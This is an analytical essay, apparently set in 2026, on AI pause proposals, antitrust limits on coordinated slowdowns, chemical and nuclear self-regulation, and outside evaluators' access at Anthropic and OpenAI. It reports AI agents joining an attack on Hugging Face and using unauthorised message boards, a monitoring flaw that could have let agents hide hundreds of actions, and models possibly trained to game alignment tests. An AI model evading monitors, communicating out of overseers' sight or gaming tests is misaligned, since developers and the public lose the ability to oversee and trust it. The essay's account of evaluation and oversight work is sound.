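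Alexander's later post "Against SURA" argues against a different position, "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". This position holds that a company that takes the danger seriously must stop regardless of what its rivals do, and that its worried employees should quit even if they work on safety. His definition adds that SURA's supporters have no plan for what happens if the race continues anyway. thezvi's *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* quotes the definition and summarises the case against SURA. According to that case, a global pause would be best but probably won't happen, and without one a good outcome depends on having careful people at the leading companies, whom SURA would remove.

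The strength of that argument depends on how well the race would go without an agreement. As an illustration, suppose there is a 10% chance of a global agreement and a 95% chance that things go well if there is one. Suppose a careful company's decision to pause alone makes an agreement more likely, but lowers the chance of a good outcome without one by two percentage points because the company loses ground. The table shows how much the pause must raise the chance of an agreement to be justified.

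| Chance that the race goes well without an agreement | Overall chance of a good outcome if nobody stops alone | A lone pause is worthwhile if it raises the chance of an agreement from 10% to more than |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 77% | 18% |
| 10% | 18.5% | 12% |

Alexander puts the overall chance of catastrophe at 25%, which is close to the top row. Oliver Habryka, who argued with him about it, found it "extremely wild" to expect one side to solve alignment with a lead of six to twelve months. Someone who agrees with Habryka is nearer the bottom row and needs much less persuading to stop. Much of the argument over tactics is therefore a disagreement about how hard alignment is.

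thezvi accepts that the fallback matters, and that SURA would damage it if everyone followed it. But he doubts that a few more resignations or calls to stop would do so, and he thinks that few people hold the extreme position that Alexander describes. He also rejects outright the excuse that someone else would build the dangerous thing anyway.

### Pausing on a company's own terms

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) replies that Alexander chose the weakest version of a lone pause and admits as much deep into his post. In Irving's version, a leading company announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities research too. It moves the staff to alignment and products instead of firing them, and it resumes training if its pause doesn't lead others to pause. This removes much of Alexander's objection,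 because the company keeps its careful people and loses only limited ground.

Irving thinks a company can do this more easily than it can join a coordinated pause, because it can write its own definition. Companies organise their work differently, so negotiating one definition to suit them all would take a long time. A company acting alone can draw the line between its existing teams and projects, so that it disrupts less of its other work. In his plan, the company would invite other companies and governments to help strengthen the definition over time.

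The events of 2026 support him on this point. OpenAI stopped some of its training within weeks of the Hugging Face attack without needing anyone's agreement, and it used categories that fitted its own systems, such as whether a piece of work could run code. But a company that writes its own definition can also exempt its most valuable work and still call the result a pause. Publishing the definition at the start would help, because outsiders could then criticise an exemption before the company relied on it. An outsider with access to the company's records could also check that it was keeping to the definition, even if they had no part in writing it.

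Irving also disputes the idea that a conditional promise is easier to obtain than an actual pause. A promise to stop if everyone else does seems like a smaller request because the company may never have to act on it, but to keep it, the company would have to judge whether its rivals had really stopped, using ambiguous evidence about competitors with a strong incentive to mislead it. Irving argues that companies don't usually act on such evidence. Anthropic made a related point in its June report, which described AI training as "far easier to conceal than missile silos".

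Suppose a company has four rivals and all of them have stopped. If it has a 90% chance of becoming convinced that any given rival has stopped, and these judgements are independent, it will be convinced about all four only 66% of the time. At 80% for each, this falls to 41%. The promise would often fail even if everybody acted in good faith. A company that would rather continue also has an incentive to remain unconvinced.

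Irving's own plan doesn't entirely avoid this problem. A company that will resume if others don't join must also judge what its rivals are doing, and it has the same incentive to conclude that they are still training. But under his plan the company has already stopped while it decides, so uncertainty about rivals delays the restart instead of preventing the pause. An actual pause also gives rivals something to respond to, which a promise alone may not.

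The most serious remaining objection is that an American company's pause might persuade its American rivals but have no effect on Chinese developers, whom Amodei puts no more than 6 to 12 months behind. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, instead treats the short lead as a reason to pause. He thinks that making AI very safe will take many years of slower development, far longer than any lead America has, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause first, partly to show China that the offer was serious, and resume only if negotiations failed, and then as slowly as possible. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, although he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely.

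A six-week pause uses up only part of a six-month lead, so the objection that pausing gives up a company's lead is much weaker against a short trial than against an open-ended stop. A company could announce at the start how long it would pause, what its rivals would have to do for the pause to continue, and who outside the company would judge whether they had done it.

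## When developers design the slowdown for the whole industry

Most of what developers asked for in 2026 was a slowdown that would also bind their rivals. This changes the conflict of interest, because a developer deciding whether to pause alone gains by finding that it needn't, while one drafting a rule for everyone may gain from slowing down, as long as the rule holds its rivals back more than it holds back the developer.

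### How a costly rule can pay

In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained how a company can profit from a measure that makes its own product more expensive to supply. If the measure hurts its rivals more, they will produce less or charge more, and the company can raise its price. It gains if its price rises by more than its cost per unit does.

Suppose a company sells 100 units at $10 each and spends $8 on each one, for a profit of $200. A new safety rule adds 50 cents to its unit cost and $2 to its rivals', and the market price rises to $11. If the company still sells 100 units, its profit rises to $250. Unlike in a price war, it doesn't have to lose money first, and no rival has to go out of business.

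AI rules can have this effect even if nobody intends it, because many compliance costs don't grow with sales. Audits costing $50 million a year would take 0.1% of revenue from a developer with $50 billion in sales, but 10% from one with $500 million.

The economist Bruce Yandle described the politics of such rules in *Bootleggers and Baptists*, also from 1983. In the American South, Baptists supported laws that closed liquor stores on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers liked these laws because closing the stores removed their legal competition for a day. Politicians could please both groups while talking only about morality.

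The bootleggers' support didn't make the Baptists wrong about alcohol, but it mattered for the form of the law, because bootleggers wanted the shops shut and didn't want the police to stop illegal sales. In AI, one company can be both the Baptist and the bootlegger, so we can learn more from the details of its proposal than from its motives.

One such detail is what the slowdown limits. Suppose the leading developer is three months ahead. If everyone must work at half speed, the second company needs six months to reach the point where the leader is today. But if no company may pass a certain level of capability without proving that its safeguards work, the leader reaches that level first and has to wait. If its proof takes more than three months, the second company catches up, although it must then pass the same test.

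A leader interested only in its market position would therefore prefer a speed limit to a checkpoint. It might like export controls even better, since a ban on selling advanced chips to China slows Chinese developers and does little harm to American ones.

### The proposals of 2026

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter came out on 28 July, and OpenAI says it helped with the wording. thezvi notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Some signers, such as Amodei and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, already had the power to slow a company down.

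The letter's signers wanted international "technical and governance tools" for pacing AI but didn't ask any company to slow down at the time (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many signers didn't want a pause, only the ability to have one later. The letter didn't define pacing, but about a week later an outside group, the AI Futures Project, defined it in *How to pace the US frontier* as moderating when AIs above a specified level of capability get built in a given jurisdiction.

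Amodei was more specific in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps, which he said companies and governments needn't take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives embedded evaluators access like an employee's, so that outsiders can check what it is doing. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to "unchecked" progress, with help from their governments.
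3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

For the second step, the law firm Holland & Knight describes possible checkpoints, where the developer of a model with a given capability would need certain safety certifications before going further. Amodei also suggested limits on the computing power used for training, the structure of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI.

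He ranked the possible global agreements by difficulty, according to the Los Angeles Times article *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. A ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Testing before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself harder still. A substantial limit on the overall rate of progress would be the hardest.

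Meanwhile, he wanted to keep China behind. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists limits on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against theft of models, and measures against unauthorised distillation (training a model on a rival's outputs). Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI development through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

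The export limits do have a safety purpose, as Amodei argues, because a bigger American lead would make it less risky for American companies to slow down. But he would ask Chinese developers to accept the limits before any agreement gave them something in return, so they would have good reason to doubt that the slowdown was meant to benefit them too.

On 29 September, Donald Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, engage an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and make an independent board committee responsible for seeing that problems get fixed.

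None of these four layers limits the pace of development. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the signers didn't agree on a common auditor or a testing method, and said the companies would meet regularly to set standards themselves. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes a concession that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The president preferred the term "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

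Amodei went further on 30 November, after Anthropic had sold its shares. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improving AI, and pacing. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, government agencies or organisations they license would do the testing. The law would block the training or release of models that reached certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

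| Proposal | Who would define the pace | Who would verify it | What binds the proposers first |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter, July | An international effort that doesn't exist yet | Nobody yet, since the tools don't exist | Nothing |
| Amodei's three steps, September | Developers and democratic governments, later other governments too | Embedded evaluators | Anthropic's promise of access, with no limit on its speed |
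| White House Accord, September | Nobody | An auditor or evaluator working with each company | A voluntary promise of controls and audits |
| Amodei's outline of a law, November | Legislators | Public agencies or testers they license, with embedded evaluators | Voluntary steps, including the six-week training delay |

### The cartel charge

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, but objects to Amodei being the one to propose the remedy. Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for slowing it, and was preparing to sell shares while advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf thinks Amodei's essay is a reason to stop entrusting him with so much power, even if his concern is genuine.

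The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that heavy regulation would "strangle new companies in the cradle", because only rich, established developers could afford to comply. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, complained to similar effect that a few powerful labs in one country would set the limits for everyone. (Gomez has a commercial interest in the matter too.)

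The law Anthropic proposed in June would exempt small companies, such as a start-up with ten employees. It would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and have either over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion a year in AI research spending, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. But a company just above the revenue threshold would, like the smaller developer in the audit example, pay a hundred times the leader's share of its revenue. The exemption ends at about the size at which a company might become a threat to Anthropic. A fee that rose with revenue would fix much of this problem.

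The share offering explains less than the critics suggest. It could explain the September essay, which came two months before the sale, but it less easily explains the November essay, which came after. OpenAI said it would hold off going public in 2026 while it worked on safety, according to the Los Angeles Times, and Sam Altman still supported pacing. Elon Musk, whose xAI was further behind, supported it too. If the plan would only freeze Anthropic's lead, Anthropic's rivals had no commercial reason to welcome it.

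Their support doesn't refute the accusation of a cartel, though, since a cartel is meant to benefit all its members. OpenAI also had a particular reason to want a general slowdown. It had just paused some of its own training, and a general slowdown would keep others from using that time to get ahead.

### Three tests for a proposal

Outsiders can't settle the argument about motives, but they can ask whether the developer proposing a plan is already giving something up for it. The July letter's signers gave up very little. Anthropic gave up some staff time and secrecy for its embedded evaluators, and probably more for its six-week training delay, although investors seemed untroubled by the delay.

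In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (thezvi), Amodei offers a longer list of sacrifices, including strict filters on biology questions and a refusal to sell to Chinese-owned companies. He was replying to Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate who had listed the company's $500 billion of deals for computing power and its heavy spending on speeding up its research. Both lists seem accurate. Anthropic has made sacrifices for caution in particular products while continuing to invest in going faster, so it passes this test for some of its proposals but not for a slowdown as a whole.

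A second test is whether the proposer would accept the same rule if it were behind. Anthropic has some evidence in its favour, because Amodei asked the US Senate for testing and auditing in 2023, when OpenAI was well ahead. But he didn't ask for a slowdown then. He now writes that pausing made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. That is a reasonable argument, and the Hugging Face attack gave him a new one. Still, he came to favour slowing down at about the time his company took the lead.

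Amodei could remove some of this doubt by writing rules that will still apply if the order of the companies changes. Calvin quotes Anthropic as saying, after the White House Accord, that "you can't do safety from second place". A company that believes this will find it hard to support any rule that could make it lose first place. Amodei takes a milder view in a footnote to his November essay, writing that a careful company can still influence the others when it isn't leading, but less powerfully. If so, a checkpoint that let rivals catch up would be tolerable. A limit on using AI to do AI research would also be a fairly large sacrifice for Anthropic to propose, since it relies heavily on such research.

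The third test is whether someone other than the developer makes the finding. Amodei's November outline does well on this, because public agencies or licensed testers would do the mandatory testing. Anthropic's conduct outside the essay is less consistent. In the autumn, a draft bill it had shared with Congress leaked. Calvin argued that the bill would make it extremely hard for the government to block a dangerous model, and would override significant parts of state law. thezvi thought it was stronger than a rival bill in some ways, weaker in others, and not clearly better than no bill.

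The November essay is better because in it Amodei opposes broad federal override of state laws and any weakening of companies' liability for harm, and writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", as thezvi quotes him. Anthropic has said that it will extend the training delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety progress by January. It could act on Amodei's statement immediately by letting its embedded evaluators decide whether that progress is sufficient.

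The Accord does worst on this test. Each company works with its own evaluator, which reports to that company's board, and the companies write the standards together. The letter leaves the question open.

### When slowing down together is illegal

Developers have a legal reason not to simply agree among themselves to slow down. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight explains that courts usually apply the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. But some agreements are illegal per se, meaning courts won't weigh their benefits. These include bare agreements among competitors to restrict output, and a pact to release better models more slowly could look very much like one.

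Good intentions may not protect developers from antitrust law if they agree to slow down together. In 1978, a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. In 1990, the Court ruled against a group of Washington lawyers who had refused to represent poor defendants until the city raised their fees, even though better pay might have improved the defence those clients received.

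An agreement's legal risk depends heavily on its wording and structure. Holland & Knight contrasts a promise to "collectively slow capability development" with one to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The second is much safer legally, but it does nothing to stop the race. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which treats joint research ventures more leniently, offers only partial protection.

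Uncertainty about antitrust law may discourage even lawful agreements. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that the possibility of an antitrust case can deter useful cooperation, such as testing each other's models or sharing incident reports. American regulators had joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors until 2024. That year, Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on what AI developers could lawfully do together.

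Amodei proposes pacing AI development through "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". Gomez replied that a small group of commercially aligned companies shouldn't write the rules for such an important technology "behind an antitrust waiver". Gomez has a point, because antitrust law exists to protect customers and smaller rivals from this sort of arrangement. A narrower waiver could let companies agree on tests and safeguards but require a public authority to approve any limit on speed.

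A law that slows everyone down raises no antitrust problem, since the companies wouldn't be agreeing on anything. Companies may also lobby for such a law together. In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), a small coal company accused the miners' union and the big coal companies of trying to drive small mines out of business by raising wages, and of lobbying the labour secretary as part of the plan. The Supreme Court held that joint lobbying of officials doesn't break antitrust law, even when the lobbyists want to eliminate competition. Antitrust law therefore guards against a private pact to slow AI, but offers little protection against a developer that lobbies Congress for a law that raises its rivals' costs.

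Altman said in September that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to address safety. He was right about most safety work. A company can slow its own training, admit evaluators and tighten its security without asking a rival. The exemption matters for a joint limit on speed, which would keep a cautious company from falling behind its rivals. Geoffrey Irving's plan, in which a company stops alone and resumes if others don't join, falls between acting alone and agreeing to a joint limit. The company would make its own decision, but a lawyer might worry that stating its condition publicly amounted to making an offer to its competitors.

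### Coordinated pausing and the shared auditor

Three years earlier, Alaga and Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI had proposed a joint slowdown in *Coordinated pausing*. Evaluators would test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop training and releasing that model and similar ones, restrict access to similar models already in use, and stop publishing related research. The other developers would hear about the failure and do the same. The developer of the failed model would investigate and add safeguards, and work would resume only once certain safety thresholds were met.

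This arrangement makes it easier for a developer to report a dangerous capability honestly, because it no longer has to stop alone. But its rivals now have to stop because of a result about someone else's model, and they will want to argue that their own models aren't similar. Alaga and Schuett leave it to later research to define "similar" and to set the level of danger that counts as a failure.

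That level would have to be high, because the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of tests. Suppose five developers each test two new models a year, and each test has an independent 2% chance of wrongly failing a safe model. The chance of at least one needless industry-wide pause in a year is then about 18%. For a single company testing only its own two models, the chance would be about 4%.

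The scheme comes in four versions. In the first, it is voluntary, and only public pressure enforces it. In the second, developers agree among themselves to pause under certain conditions, and could face liability if they made the agreement a binding contract. In the third, a single auditor tests the models of several developers, who all agree to pause if any model fails. In the fourth, the law requires both the tests and the pauses.

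The shared auditor has clear advantages over the first two. It can apply one standard to every developer, and its contracts would give it the right to warn the other developers without their having to exchange secrets. Alaga and Schuett think using a third party might avoid some antitrust concerns, though probably not all. Courts have punished competitors who coordinated through a common partner, and these developers would still have agreed to stop together.

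The Accord's outside assessors are a much weaker version of this. Each works with one company, and the signers didn't commit to stopping when an assessor finds a problem at another company. Under coordinated pausing, someone would have had to decide after the Hugging Face attack whether Anthropic's models were similar enough to OpenAI's that Anthropic should pause too.

### What happened in chemicals and nuclear power

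Other industries have written safety rules for themselves after a disaster. In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Over the next few years the chemical industry created Responsible Care, a programme of principles and codes of practice on matters such as pollution and accident prevention. The American trade association made the programme a condition of membership, but it didn't require outside inspections during the 1990s and didn't expel companies that fell short.

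Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme's results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used emissions data that some 1,500 companies had reported to the federal government from 1987 to 1996 for about 3,600 facilities. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility with others of its size and industry, so that a plant didn't count as dirty just for being large. Companies that were dirtier than their peers were more likely to belong to the programme. After it started, members improved more slowly than non-members.

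A later study, *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), matched members' plants with statistically similar plants outside the programme and followed them to 2001. It estimated that taking part raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, while the average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4% a year. Neither study could assign companies to the programme at random, and the programme covered more than emissions. But the two studies offer little evidence that members kept their promises better than outsiders did.

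Responsible Care seems to have worked better as protection for the industry's reputation. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), Michael Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical company lowered the share prices of others, and that this effect shrank after the programme began. Membership was useful even to a company that changed very little, which helps explain why dirty companies joined. The White House Accord could appeal to companies for the same reason.

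American nuclear operators did better with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they founded in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. INPO sends teams of experienced engineers to inspect every plant about every two years. It rates each plant and shares the ratings with the other companies' chief executives, so a poor performer has to face its peers. Insurers also take the ratings into account.

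Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to between one and two a decade later. INPO can't take all the credit, because every American operator belonged to it, which left researchers no outsiders for comparison, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was tightening its own rules at the same time. INPO also missed the corrosion that had eaten most of the way through the reactor lid at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio by 2002. Still, its methods were much stricter than Responsible Care's.

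Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) gives the best-known account of why INPO worked. The operators believed that another serious accident anywhere could destroy the industry, so each had a strong interest in how the others behaved. INPO was also backed by a regulator that could close a plant. For years, INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania without getting its owner, Philadelphia Electric, to fix the problems. In 1987 the regulator shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's board a scathing letter, and the company's top two executives soon left.

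To secure the operators' cooperation, INPO keeps its plant reports confidential. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the regulator to withhold copies of those reports from the public. Operators may have been franker as a result, but outsiders have had to take much of INPO's work on trust.

AI developers resemble the nuclear operators in some respects. There are few of them, and the Hugging Face attack showed that one company's accident can put pressure on all the others. However, they have no common inspectorate, and no American regulator has a clear power to stop a training run. They also compete for the same customers. In the 1980s most nuclear operators were local monopolies, and state regulators often let them recover the cost of safety work through electricity prices. Philadelphia Electric's customers could not switch to another supplier, but an AI developer that spent two months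 satisfying inspectors could lose business to a rival.

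## What outside evaluators may see and publish

Until 2026, outsiders who tested AI models usually saw much less than INPO's inspectors, who could walk around a reactor and question the people who ran it. A developer gave the testers a nearly finished model for a short time, then decided what to do about their results. OpenAI has arranged this kind of testing since GPT-4. Outside teams apply their own methods to an early version of a model and report on a particular capability. For GPT-5, the capabilities tested included hacking, deception and planning laboratory work.

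Even when testers choose their own methods, the developer controls most of the evidence. It picks the version they test and how long they have it. If a model behaves well in 100 tests out of 100, it may be safe, or the developer may have trained it on very similar tests. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is hard to tell whether companies' training simply teaches models to game the tests of alignment. Testers would need access to the training data, not just the model, to look for such tests in it.

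Testing before release also misses dangers that arise before a model is due for release. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was internal, so an evaluator who saw only models due for release might never have examined it. In an exercise that began in February 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR their most capable internal models, along with the reasoning the models write as they work, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Embedding is meant to go further by letting evaluators work inside the company, read its records and question its engineers.

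### Six days with the Hugging Face evidence

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows what evaluators can learn inside a company and how limited time restricts them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, carried out the investigation at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI planned a two-day visit, then invited them back twice, for six days in total.

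Without the extra time, the investigation's conclusions would have rested on about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI, the company under investigation, had chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. Those were the transcripts the investigators had on their first two visits. After they pointed out that the data was incomplete, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts that overlapped with the earlier set. It had found these with a simple search for agents that used the main message board.

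The three investigators could not have read all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts in six days. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process and generate. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, which takes roughly 42 hours to read at 300 words a minute. If each investigator had read for ten hours a day, together they would have finished about four transcripts of a million tokens each.

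They therefore gave most of the analysis to AI agents, which METR describes as much less reliable than human researchers. Greenblatt wrote that the agents' output often missed key details or was wrong or overconfident, according to the magazine Mother Jones. The investigators relied on OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol for this work, and other copies of Sol had taken part in the attack. METR reported no sign that Sol skewed the analysis, but an evaluator would ideally use a tool that wasn't under investigation.

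The agreed scope also limited what METR's investigators could conclude. OpenAI set the dates, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The questions covered what the agents did and why, but not whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, whether its own investigation was sound or whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI had already revealed that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, but this was also out of scope.

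OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. For example, METR's private report had more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed it to publish only thirty, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR wrote that its report noted any other redaction that was important to its conclusions. It also disclosed that its worry about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators had affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction. METR stood by its conclusions, but readers can't see what it would have written without that worry, which would remain even if OpenAI gave up its right to redact.

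That summer, METR and Redwood also tried embedding researchers at OpenAI to review its monitoring system. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each sent one researcher, who worked under escort on devices that never left the building. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't checked the fixes.

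### Anthropic's three levels of access

Amodei had said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". But *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, said that as of 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

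When METR reviewed Anthropic's August Risk Report, Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't already public. On 15 October, Anthropic announced much more generous terms for METR. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, and Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and details of how its models are built. METR may publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

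UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment. This may matter as much as the computer access, because employees can point out problems that the evaluators wouldn't have known to search for.

So far only METR has this level of access, the highest of three. Evaluators at the lowest level do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. One of them, the nonprofit SecureBio, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons part of the August report. Evaluators at the middle level receive more information and can publish without permission, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly.

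Anthropic says it needs approval rights over new evaluators' reports while they learn how its models work and build a relationship with the company. A trial period is reasonable for people who will handle valuable secrets. But Anthropic also decides which evaluators gain more rights, and it has said it will consider expanding SecureBio's after the current review. An evaluator that hopes for more access has a reason to write a report Anthropic will like. Anthropic could reduce this incentive by publishing the conditions for gaining more rights and letting someone else judge whether an evaluator has met them.

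### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The most detailed public terms are Apollo Research's, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes at length. (Mowshowitz is the blogger known as thezvi.) Six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models might secretly work against their developers. They will assess four claims:

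1. Training didn't give the models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
2. Demanding tests don't provoke them into doing so.
3. They haven't attempted it during use inside the company.
4. The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, even if that information is the evidence for a conclusion, but can't ask for a removal "simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

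A stricter rule applies to what employees tell Apollo. Suppose an engineer mentions that her team once switched off a monitor for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it (the agreement calls this attestation) or if Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. The rule has a sensible purpose, because an engineer may be mistaken or know only part of the story. But Apollo's independent evidence must come from records that OpenAI has agreed to provide, and these cover only certain models and periods.

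METR plans two assessments. The first will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's monitors may have missed. METR will choose its own priorities, but only within that run and the access agreed with OpenAI. The second will test the monitors themselves, though the two sides have reached only a preliminary agreement on it.

Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs late in a model's development, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Transluce can access only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance, Mother Jones reports. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. It will help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems during training. It will publish some of what it learns,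 but its findings are mainly for those researchers. This is useful safety work, but it's closer to consulting than to an outside check.

The table compares the Hugging Face investigation with two of the later arrangements.

| Term | METR at OpenAI, Hugging Face investigation | METR at Anthropic, from October | Apollo at OpenAI, from November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the questions | Both sides agreed on seven, and OpenAI set the dates | METR controls its methods and criteria, according to Anthropic | Four agreed claims about particular models and periods |
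| Who picks the people | METR supplied the team and asked to speak to OpenAI's researchers | Anthropic picked METR and encourages staff to talk to it | OpenAI picked Apollo and approves the employees it may interview, though Apollo can suggest names |
| What the developer can withhold | Anything non-public except the general scope and terms | Customer data, privileged information and model architecture | Confidential material, or access for reasons of feasibility, security or intellectual property |
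| Whether evaluators can disclose the withholding | Yes, in agreed wording or a general statement | Yes, and METR can dispute it publicly | Yes, and Apollo can explain how it affects the conclusions |
| Whether a finding obliges the developer to act | No duty announced | No duty announced | No duty announced |

An evaluator's right to disclose that a developer redacted a finding can be valuable even when the finding itself stays secret. Suppose readers think there is a 20% chance that an evaluator has found something bad about a safeguard. They expect the developer to redact half of bad findings and a tenth of good ones, since even good findings can contain trade secrets. If readers learn that the developer redacted this finding, the chance that it was bad rises to 56%. If the evaluator can't mention the redaction, readers have no reason to change their estimate. A developer that knows readers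 will reason this way has an incentive to redact less, at least when the finding is good.

### Altman's pledge of equal access

In September, Altman responded to Anthropic's plan by pledging that OpenAI would also give evaluators "employee-like access". Critics say the November agreements fall well short of this. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story carried by Boise State Public Radio, she asked people to imagine an employee who had no Slack and could discuss company information only with pre-approved colleagues.

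If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. In many cases, OpenAI also approves each member of the evaluator's team, according to Mother Jones. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's alignment assessment would be "less expansive" than the one METR proposed in October.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and can request official statements about things they learn informally. In its announcement, OpenAI tied the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz thinks the programme plausibly meets those commitments but not Altman's pledge, which the announcement didn't mention. He still welcomes it, because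 nobody forced OpenAI to set it up and he considers all four choices good.

The critics are right about access. Equal access wouldn't have to be unlimited, since employees can't see everything either. After the Hugging Face attack, for example, OpenAI withdrew the main model involved from its own researchers as well as from METR. But employees can talk to colleagues without first getting them onto a list, and Anthropic, a competitor, was already willing to let evaluators do the same. OpenAI did better on its separate promise of editorial independence, because it can't remove a finding from Apollo's reports just for being embarrassing. But Apollo could still end up publishing a conclusion without the evidence needed to persuade readers.

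### The dismissed researchers

By the time OpenAI announced these terms, it had fired three safety researchers in a dispute over contact with outsiders. On 1 October it confirmed that it had parted with them for mishandling sensitive information, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. The Wall Street Journal identified the three as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The allegations included passing material to an outside AI safety organisation, which the first reports didn't name, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*.

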